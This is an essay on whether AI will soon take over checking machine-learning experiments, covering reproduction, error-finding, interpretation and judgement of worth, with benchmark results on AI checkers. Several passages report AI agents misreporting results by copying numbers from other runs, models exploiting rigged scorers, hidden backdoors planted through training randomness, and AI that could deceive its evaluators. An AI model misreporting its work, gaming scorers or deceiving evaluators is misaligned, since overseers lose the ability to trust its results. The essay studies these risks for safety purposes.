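# Whether AI will soon take over the checking of experiments as well as running them

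## The question, and what checking an experiment involves

Machine learning research relies largely on experiments, in which a researcher changes how a model learns, trains it, measures it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and compares the score with the one from before the change. Execution is writing the code for a specified experiment, running it and producing the result. Checking, or verification, is scrutinising the experiment and its result to decide whether to believe the claim drawn from it. Until recently people did both. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and they expect AI to take over most AI research and development within a few years. Whether and how soon AI also takes over checking will determine who can notice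 when that research goes wrong.

### One experiment at four levels

Suppose an AI agent is asked to improve a small language model at school mathematics. It adds machine-written worked solutions to the training data, then reports that the benchmark score rose from 54 to 56 per cent because the model learned to reason in steps. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on assignments like this. Each agent gets a base language model, a target benchmark, one processor and ten hours to raise the score by whatever training it can devise.

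Someone now has to decide what to make of the two points. The lowest level of checking is reproduction: does a rerun give the same numbers? The checker takes the agent's code, data and settings, runs them again and looks for 54 and 56. If the second figure comes out at 54.5, the agent may have copied its 56 from a different run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) documents this fault in papers written by AI research agents. The numbers are real but belong to another run, so finding a figure somewhere in the logs proves little. The study's automatic checker could vouch for 23% of claims, with over 90% of those correct, and left the rest to people. In *RECLAIM* (2026), where agents try to reproduce the claims of published papers, an auditor traces every number to the command that produced it and treats missing evidence as failure. Missing evidence is common. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026),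 in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with code but only 38% with the execution traces or random seeds needed to repeat a run. (A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data.)

A rerun repeats every mistake in the original, so even if it gives 56 again, that result can be worthless. At the second level, error-finding, the checker looks for anything wrong in the code, data or statistics. For example, the worked solutions might contain questions from the benchmark, so that the model has partly memorised the test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the developers of these Nvidia models searched their post-training data for material from 30 benchmarks. They removed 20,671 samples, which were only about 0.09% of the data but matched questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

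Errors in code and in comparisons can be just as hard to notice. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several open models to reason in Greek and published an unusually frank list of their mistakes. In one case, a program that split up the model's output left a stray marker in front of correct answers, and the AI judge marked them wrong. Fixing the program turned an apparent loss in language quality into a gain. In another case, they wrote in an early draft that a model had improved from 63.2 to 75.8 on commonsense questions, but the 63.2 was the score of a different company's model. Their model had started at 82.4, so it had lost 6.6 points.

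A two-point gain is most exposed on the statistics. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing nothing but the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They give a formula for the number of runs, *n*, that each version needs before a real difference is likely to show:

*n* ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × *σ* / *Δ*)²

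Here *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *Δ* is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detection. With their *σ* of 4.4 and a *Δ* of 2, the formula gives about 100 runs of each version. Three runs provide only a rough estimate of *σ*, but even at 2.3, the lower end of its confidence interval, the formula gives 28 runs of each version.

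In other settings, a two-point gain is reliable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, But Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points over three seeds, where the unmodified model's score moved by only half a point. With that spread, the formula shows that one run of each version is enough. So the checker cannot tell whether a gain is real from its size alone. The checker also needs an estimate of the noise for the particular model and benchmark, which costs money to measure. *Signal and Noise* (2025) offers a cheaper estimate for large models, taken from the last few saved versions of a single training run. Testing also adds noise, even without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds on small reasoning benchmarks. One of these has just 30 questions, so each extra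 correct answer adds about three points.

The third level of checking is interpretation, or whether the result supports the claim. Suppose the rerun matches, the data are clean and the gain holds over many seeds. The agent claimed that the model had learned to reason in steps, but it may only have learned to put its answer on the last line, where the scoring program looks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions in 12 out of 12 trained versions and took it for forgetting. When they put the same questions in a constrained answer format, the loss turned into a gain of 1.7 points. The original loss was measured correctly, so repeating the measurement did not reveal that the interpretation was wrong. The pre-pretraining study also has a real result that is easy to misinterpret: training a model on an artificial formal language before ordinary text improves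 it. The paper attributes the gain to the model getting better at retrieving text verbatim. The more obvious explanation, that the model gets a head start in grammar, does not hold up.

Automatic checkers can misinterpret both results and claims. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to mistake errors for signal and advises working from the raw data. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a framework in which several tools separately check an AI-produced result. If all the tools rely on the same misinterpretation of the claim, the error can pass, and only a person who knows what the claim was meant to say can catch it.

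At the last level, judgement of worth, the checker decides whether the result is important and trustworthy enough to build on. For the two-point gain, this means weighing whether it would hold in a larger model, how much computing power it requires, and whether the next project should depend on it. A mistake at this level leads to wasted work later. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks treating flat scores as a data problem and assembled five more training sets before they ran the seed comparison. That comparison took one additional training run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

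The opposite mistake is to discard good work. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the one it eventually replaced. She separates integrity filtering, which covers basic requirements such as reproducible numbers and genuine citations, from epistemic filtering, which ranks work by its scientific value. She thinks current AI is suited to integrity filtering. For epistemic filtering, nobody has found a set of detectable signs that is both necessary and sufficient. Integrity filtering includes reproducing results and finding the more obvious errors, while most checking beyond that is epistemic.

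### Two positions, one essay

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on the automation of AI development, contains both current answers to the question of whether AI will soon check experiments as well as run them. Anthropic says its model Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. The essay lists choosing which problems matter, recognising dead ends and knowing "which results to trust" among the areas where humans have a comparative advantage "for now". Anthropic considers it likely, on present evidence, that people will go on setting directions and judging results while AI does most of the rest.

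The view that judging results will stay a human strength is older than the essay. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) all agreed that automation over the next five years would centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Imperial College London's *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* argues in economic terms that as AI makes ideas abundant, the ability to tell which discoveries deserve trust becomes scarce, though it also calls for automated checks to supply part of that ability. Hullman attributes a more modest version of the view to proponents of AI review, in which machines verify quality and people judge novelty and significance. This version gives machines most of the lower three levels and keeps the fourth for people.

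Anthropic's essay also mentions the rival position, that research taste, meaning skill in judging which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing, might be "just another AI capability that AI systems fail at for a time" and then master. On this view, checking is a task like any other. Where developers have an answer key, meaning an independent record of the right verdict, they can score an AI checker against it and train on the score. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI will solve every solvable task whose solutions are easy to verify, and the AI researcher Karpathy expects tasks that are hard to verify to lag. Supporters can also cite *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), in which the best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

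Anthropic groups taste with deciding which results to trust, but progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other. Researchers use taste mostly before anyone knows the outcome, while checking starts from a finished result with code and data attached, which gives a machine much more to work with.

### What comparative advantage does and does not settle

A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up the least other work by doing it. This is a weaker condition than absolute advantage, which means doing the task better than others, and even a party that is worse at everything can meet it. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses the textbook case of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from his deals. Anthropic's alignment researchers reason the same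 way about their own time, since an hour they spend on a well-specified problem is an hour they can't spend on vaguer work that needs human judgement more.

Some invented figures show how this applies to checking.

| | Experiments in a day | Or checks in a day | Experiments given up per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| AI | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| AI with faster checking | 20 | 200 | 0.1 |

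The AI in the second row checks ten times as fast as the person, but the person should still do the checking. If the person checks while the AI runs experiments, the day yields 20 experiments and 4 checks. If the AI makes those 4 checks instead, it runs 2 fewer experiments and the person adds only 1, for a total of 19 experiments.

In the third row the advantage has reversed, although the person's abilities haven't changed. The AI can now do four checks in the time it takes to run 0.4 of an experiment, so the swap yields 20.6 experiments and the person should be running experiments. The tipping point is when the AI can do 80 checks a day. If the AI stayed at 40 checks but ran 100 experiments, it would give up 2.5 experiments per check, and the person's comparative advantage in checking would grow. The person's best role therefore depends on whether AI improves faster at checking or at running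 experiments.

All of this assumes that AI capacity is limited. An AI has to give up an experiment to do a check only if it cannot do both, and a company with spare computing power could start another copy. *Conversation with Noah Smith* calls this condition a "producer-specific constraint". An Econlib article says the constraint is time for people and computing power for AI, and expects computing power to stay scarce because demand rises as the price falls. Restrepo (2025) models the long run with computing power that keeps expanding, and finds that wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce the human work. In the table, a person's whole day of checking is worth a tenth of the first AI's day. The figures are also based on human and AI checks being equally good, which is what the two sides dispute.

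The argument also doesn't show that the human checks are enough. With the person checking and the AI experimenting, 16 of the day's 20 experiments go unchecked. To have every experiment checked, the AI would have to cut back to about 14.7 experiments and do about 10.7 of the checks itself, nearly three quarters of them. The person would still have the comparative advantage in checking, but would see only about one result in four. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think human work may shift towards verifying experiments. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they call the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap".

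### What "soon after" means

The claim that AI will take over checking "soon after" execution means that the lag between the two will be short. For a given class of experiments, such as training changes to small language models, and a given level of checking, the lag runs from when AI can execute the experiments as well as skilled people to when it can check them at that level as well as expert human checkers. The length matters because a lag of six years would leave time to train new human checkers or build other safeguards, while a lag of six months would not.

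Each of the four levels has its own lag, and the lags may differ widely. For reproduction, the lag may be zero or even negative. Anthropic recounts that AI systems' success rate on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model reruns the code and data behind a published paper, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the ceiling fifteen months later. The lag is longest for judgement of worth. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that human judgement has to replace the answer key for the tasks that are hardest to verify, and even experienced researchers often disagree.

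The automation of execution has no single date either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the software tasks AI completes half the time are around 20 times longer when the work is easy to verify than on the standard task suite of the evaluator METR. Forecasters have begun to date such milestones separately, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does for the full automation of coding and superintelligence. A single date for all of checking would also mislead, because a date based on reproduction would suggest that the handover has largely happened, while one based on judgement of worth would suggest that it is still to come.

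## Theoretical arguments about whether checking is easy to automate

The argument that AI will take over checking experiments soon after it takes over running them starts from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat them. Developers can therefore train a model on almost anything they can score. In July 2025 Wei summarized this as "verifier's law", the claim that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

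He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth), a solution takes only seconds to check, many solutions can be checked at once (scalable), the score tracks quality closely (low noise), and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them (continuous reward). Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones meets all five. By contrast, recommending a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but testing whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can make a task more verifiable. Answers to a competition problem are trivial to check once somebody has written down the correct one, and code is easy to check once somebody has written thorough tests.

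Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But he also notes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore mostly test verifiable tasks, and they provide little evidence about how much more slowly AI improves at other tasks.

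### A checker needs its own answer key

Checking an experiment is itself a task, so the law applies to it too. Suppose developers want to train a model to judge whether to believe the two-point gain in school mathematics. They have to score its verdicts, so somebody has to know the right ones, and the benchmark doesn't provide them. Developers can use the benchmark to train an agent to raise scores, but nobody can tell from a score of 56 whether the agent leaked test questions into the training data.

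In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a checker for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 problems, generated proofs with a language model, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The checker's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematician's score and *s′* is the checker's. Because the reward didn't depend on the reasons for the score, the checker could give a flawed proof the right low score, cite a flaw that didn't exist, and still earn the full reward.

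The mathematicians therefore graded the checker's written analyses as well, and the team used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real. After the team included the meta-verifier's judgement in the checker's reward, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the checker's scores. The team used no human labels in the last two rounds of training. The checker analysed each new proof many times, the meta-verifier voted on every reported flaw, and the proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. The team found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

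This is good evidence that checking will follow soon after execution, because the team needed a human key only to get started and could then extend it automatically. But the method works for proofs because confirming a flaw that someone has described is easier than finding it, and because mathematicians mostly agree on whether a step is valid. Researchers agree much less about whether an experiment is important.

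An answer key doesn't have to be perfect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of mistakes in automatic scoring and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens. If mistakes are random, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

*J* = 1 − *FP* − *FN*

where *FP* is the share of wrong answers that the scorer accepts and *FN* is the share of right answers that it rejects. In one of the studies, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so *J* was about 0.5. Learning can survive much more noise than that. In another study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes *J* 0.2, and a Qwen model still climbed from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark. With correct rewards it reached 76%. A Llama model was less robust and collapsed when researchers reversed 30%.

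Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful than random ones. When researchers rigged a scorer to accept wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the rigging. Wei's low-noise condition is therefore too strict about random mistakes and too lenient about rare ones that a model can exploit. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

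### Where the key comes from at each level

Reproducibility can be checked by rerunning the work, so no expert has to give an opinion. In the social sciences, independent researchers have usually checked results by reanalysing the original data, which takes a lot of labour. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyse the data from 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. Of Wei's conditions, only speed is a problem, because a long training run takes just as long to repeat.

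Researchers test error-finding by planting errors in papers, because real papers don't come with a list of their mistakes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a program that scans 74 papers from eight fields for equations and paragraphs to alter, for example by flipping a sign. The researchers inspected 40 of the alterations by hand to confirm they were real errors. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), an AI agent made three faulty copies of each paper, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant, and the researchers kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. Planting errors also takes little effort. In *FLAWS* (2025), two language models produced over 13,000 errors for 623 papers.

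A key of this kind contains only the errors someone thought to plant. If a checker flags anything else, nobody can tell from the key whether it is a false alarm or a real mistake that was already in the paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* and Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) both acknowledge that planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers make naturally. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An experimenter can make a key for omissions by deleting information, but nobody has a list of everything a real paper wrongly leaves out.

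Planted errors also provide part of an answer key for checking interpretation. In *FLAWS*, the models planted an error that undermined each of a paper's central claims, changing several passages where necessary. Later replications make a better answer key. Someone runs a new experiment whose outcome will differ if the claim is wrong, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did when they repeated their commonsense questions in a constrained answer format. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) points out that direct replications are slow and costly, so many researchers try to predict their outcomes instead.

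The cost of checking may be a temporary obstacle. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than tasks that are hard to verify for other reasons. In machine learning, the AI agents that run the original experiments can also run the replications. Automating experiments therefore makes it cheaper to get the results needed to check an interpretation. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect AI to take over checking interpretations soon after it takes over running experiments. Computing power still limits how many large experiments anyone can repeat.

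The available answer key for judgements of worth is expert opinion, and sometimes there is none. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that expert opinion is informative. He cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where two committees judged the same papers and agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, so this is a lot of agreement for little effort. However, two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, close to the conference's usual rate, would agree about 62% of the time. The experts did better than chance, but a checker trained on their decisions would learn from a very noisy answer key.

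If Gupta and Joshi are right, random disagreement between experts does limited harm, but shared mistakes are worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A checker trained on those physicists' opinions would have learned to accept the aether, and collecting more opinions would not have helped.

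Wei's law therefore implies that AI will take over reproduction first, then finding the kinds of errors that people can plant, then interpretation as replications become affordable, and finally judgement of worth. This prediction could fail if skill transfers from the levels of checking that have an answer key to those that don't. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on such transfer, because they cannot measure it without a way to evaluate the harder task.

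### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people believe that checking work is easier than producing it in almost any field. If so, an AI that can do research should have little trouble checking it. Leike's essay supports this belief with everyday examples: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working. He also appeals to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, which would mean that checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems.

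The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks this is too broad a conclusion to draw from P versus NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If P and NP differ, that shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which is much less surprising. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. Wentworth's example is writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Anybody can write one in a single line, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

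*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains when checking an answer can be harder than producing one. If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two, while someone who can only check may have to try an enormous number of candidates to find it. As the number of right answers grows, producing one gets easier, but checking may remain hard. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be much harder.

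Wentworth also argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. In his view, catching fraud is easier than committing it only if investigators are allowed to miss most of it, and writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure.

A commenter replied that the buyer of work doesn't have to settle borderline cases. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is barely over. Confirming its height would take precise instruments, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives a baffling one can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

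Requiring clear evidence before accepting a claim works well for experiments. A checker told of a two-point gain can demand more seeds, complete logs or a simpler comparison, and reject the claim until they arrive. Some correct but messy results will be rejected too. A participant in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion from 2022, considers that acceptable for AI-written research proposals. They argue that rejecting every bad proposal matters much more than accepting every good one, because additional computing power can produce more proposals.

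There is less agreement about language models themselves. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging remains easier than producing even in creative work, because a judge doesn't have to search a vast space of possibilities. But judgments of creative work are only approximate, so using them to select outputs raises average quality without guaranteeing that any one output is good. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites studies in which the advantage of checking over producing is fragile when the checker is imperfect, and one in which models were better at producing than at checking.

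### A producer that works against the checker

The buyer's strategy relies on recognising unclear work. Wentworth replies to the commenter that an adversary will look for work that seems perfectly clear but is wrong. A checker facing an adversary has to cope with anything the adversary could construct, not just the mistakes that honest researchers make. Leike concedes this point and gives an example from machine learning. Someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, by controlling only the randomness in training. A reviewer who doesn't know about the technique could read all the training code and find nothing wrong.

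The 2022 discussion includes a numerical version of the worry. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible research proposals look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising ones will almost never find a correct one, and selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising doesn't improve its chances. The reply was that human researchers face the same odds in theory and still produce good work. They don't pick at random, and reviewers usually have some reason to think the researchers are trying to get things right.

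*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which looks at the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which looks at the process that produced it. A code review may catch all of an employee's accidental bugs but miss one that the employee hid on purpose. The manager can still trust the code if they have good reason to think the employee doesn't hide bugs. This kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI, so trust in its work has to depend more on checking the work itself.

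Mistakes can be hard to catch even when the AI that produced the work has no hostile intent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI researchers on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test for hidden scheming "scheming_test.py" and so reveal its purpose to the model under test. A checker that does well on randomly planted errors may therefore do worse on the errors that remain after such training.

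A second AI could search for flaws, leaving the human checker only to confirm them. The commenter who proposed the buyer's strategy also makes this argument, using security holes as an example. They may be very hard to find, but once someone has described one, attacking the software shows whether it is real. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code with a concealed flaw, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the flaw when somebody pointed it out. But confirming individual flaws doesn't establish that none are left. Adding more AI checkers helps less than it would if they were independent, because they tend to miss the same things. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

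### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith writes about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. "Number go up" research, which includes much of the work on making AI more capable, tries to improve a precise measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. In normal science, such as biology or physics, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These questions are less precise, but new experiments and mathematics keep correcting the answers, and Carlsmith thinks scientists have a fairly good record of settling them.

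Experiments and mathematics don't help much in conceptual research, where people can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. The category depends on how claims are evaluated, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he counts it as normal science because it made predictions that others could test.

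A critic objected that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. Some sources say nerve cells take about one millisecond to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and others say about ten. According to the critic, repeating the experiments would confirm both figures without revealing that the shorter one actually measures how fast the chemicals drift away. Carlsmith answered that an experiment can test this explanation once somebody suggests it. The critic accepted that a suggested gap can usually be verified, but asked how anyone could verify an AI's report that nothing is missing. Litvak's seven omissions suggest that this is a practical problem for AI checkers as well as a philosophical one.

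Most current alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. In some ways it should be easier, since researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying ways a future system might cause harm, or combining many results into a judgement that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe why this last task is especially hard. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes and have to judge how relevant those are. The results also depend on one another. If ten papers each indicate that a system is safe but all share a false assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

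Carlsmith still sees reasons for optimism. Companies that want AI to design products, plan strategy or cure diseases need to evaluate work that has no simple measure of success, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. Poor evaluation also slows research on AI capabilities, which leaves more time for alignment. Experiments can improve evaluation methods too. For example, researchers can plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them, or test whether non-specialists working with an AI can reach a recent result in string theory that the AI has never seen.

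He also explains why this may not be enough. A company that misjudges a capabilities experiment loses time and money but can try again, whereas it might not get a second chance if it wrongly judges a dangerous system to be safe. Solutions from other fields could arrive too late, because companies may automate AI research long before they automate biology. Companies might also get around the problem by training models on measurable tasks until they become good at everything else, but by then the models could be powerful enough to deceive their evaluators. Commercial pressure is strongest where bad evaluation soon loses money, and an overconfident safety assessment may not lose the company any money for years.

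### What each argument predicts

If Wei's law holds for checking, AI checkers should already be good at reproduction and should improve quickly at finding the kinds of errors that researchers can plant. They should improve slowly at judging worth, and the gap between these levels of checking should grow for as long as only some of them have an answer key. A model that judged worth as well as it found planted errors would count against this prediction, because it would mean that the skill carries over to work without an answer key.

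If Wentworth is right, AI checkers should be much better at confirming a flaw someone has described than at establishing that a paper has none. His critics can accept this and still expect delegation to work, as long as people recognise real flaws quickly once they see them and can send unclear work back. Cases where experts needed weeks to confirm a flaw already pointed out to them would seriously weaken the critics' argument.

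According to the argument from adversarial producers, a checker will become less accurate when developers train the producer against it, even if the checker did well on ordinary papers beforehand. Different AI checkers should also miss similar mistakes.

If Carlsmith's argument is right, checking should be easier to automate for experimental work than for conceptual work. That gap should narrow if methods that companies develop for commercial purposes also work for alignment. Success at checking benchmark gains would reveal little about the gap, so testing for it requires tasks that people can evaluate only by their own judgement.

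## Tests of AI checkers on errors that are already known

Wei's law implies that AI should get good at reproducing results first, and then at catching the kinds of errors that people can plant. Researchers have tested both since 2024, and the best scores have risen from poor to nearly perfect in under two years. But these tests are narrower than checking a new experiment, and AI checkers have done less well on machine learning research.

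### Rerunning published code

*CORE-Bench* (2024), the usual test of reproduction, turned 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine into 270 tasks. In the hardest version, an AI agent gets a paper's code, data and readme file, but no instructions for running them. It must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, including the figures. In 2024 the benchmark's own agent solved 60% of the easiest tasks, while scores on the hardest were about 20%.

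Several well-known models still scored low on CORE-Bench in 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 33.3% for GPT-4.1 and 26.7% for GPT-5 on the hardest version. In December 2025 the team behind the leaderboard announced that the benchmark was solved, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had run Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model with different software around it, and the score was close to the maximum after the team corrected a few grading errors.

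Much of the jump comes from the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and read files. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same tasks with two scaffolds, and it scored 51.3% with the benchmark's original scaffold and 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex. The older GPT-5 reached 84.6% with Codex on a corrected set of tasks. Models could therefore probably reproduce most of these papers some months before the published scores showed it. Estimates of when checking will be automated are likely to be off by a similar amount if they are based on benchmark scores.

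Nadgir and colleagues also read the agents' logs. They found 15 mistakes in the tasks or their grading, and 20 tasks that an agent could answer without rerunning anything, for example by copying the number from an earlier run's file without checking it. These faults had been hard to see when agents were too weak to reach them. After the team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, the best agent scored 100% on 39 tasks and the next four scored 97.4%. Two agents got everything right on 19 other tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

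The benchmark only includes papers whose code someone had already run. *RECLAIM* points out that a test like this can't show what happens with papers that came without working code. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, a test on biomedical papers, an agent with a full set of tools reproduced 20 of 33. Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high as those with restricted access, so a better agent would remove only part of the shortfall.

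When a reproduction fails, someone still has to work out whether the error is in the original paper or the reproduction. Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI redo 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method, according to an article in The Economist quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). The AI and the original authors were responsible for roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, and the authors' share grew with better models. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on 4,452 published packages of code and data, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Most of the remaining work is deciding which of these discrepancies matter, and rerunning the analysis can't settle that.

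People could concentrate on doubtful cases if agents' stated confidence showed which tasks they had probably failed. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents to state their confidence after each task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence also separated successes from failures no better than random guessing.

### From 21% recall to 99%

Error-finding started from a similarly low level, and an old figure for it is still being cited. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, says that current AI finds only 21% of errors in manuscripts. This matches a May 2025 result from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, which tested models on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the known errors (its recall). Only 6.1% of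 the problems it reported were known errors (its precision), although some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed. Every other model scored close to zero.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measures how quickly checkers have improved since then. Both are economists and run a University of Zurich project that used AI to write 1,000 papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Paying skilled people to review them all would have cost too much, so the economists needed AI checkers and a way to tell how good those checkers were.

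They began by writing a codebook of the errors that a policy evaluation can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). They give the example of an AI-written paper that claims to have downloaded US Census Bureau data, run a particular kind of regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good checker should catch any part of this claim that is false.

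In the main test, each paper contains one known error from the codebook, and a checker's score is its recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 configurations, which differ in model and setup. They tested 18 of these for interference, using papers with two errors, and 10 for whether they give the same verdict when repeating a check.

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found about 30% of the errors in early 2025. By February 2026 the best models found five out of six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Checking also became cheaper. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the price for finding 20% fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

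Low prices make it practical to have several models check every paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that combinations made up largely of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were especially good value. Litvak also found that combining models helped. In his test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, the best single system found 71 and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no more errors, so the gain came from using different models. A review by GPT-5.5, the best model in his test, cost about 30 cents per paper.

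The 99% figure applies only to papers with a single error, and recall drops when a paper has several. Papers usually do have several. According to the Economist article, an AI checker found errors in all 1,000 of the project's papers, and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Even if recall didn't drop, a checker with an 83% chance of finding each error independently would find all the errors in a five-error paper only 39% of the time. At 99% it would find them all 95% of the time, but the true figure is lower because recall does drop.

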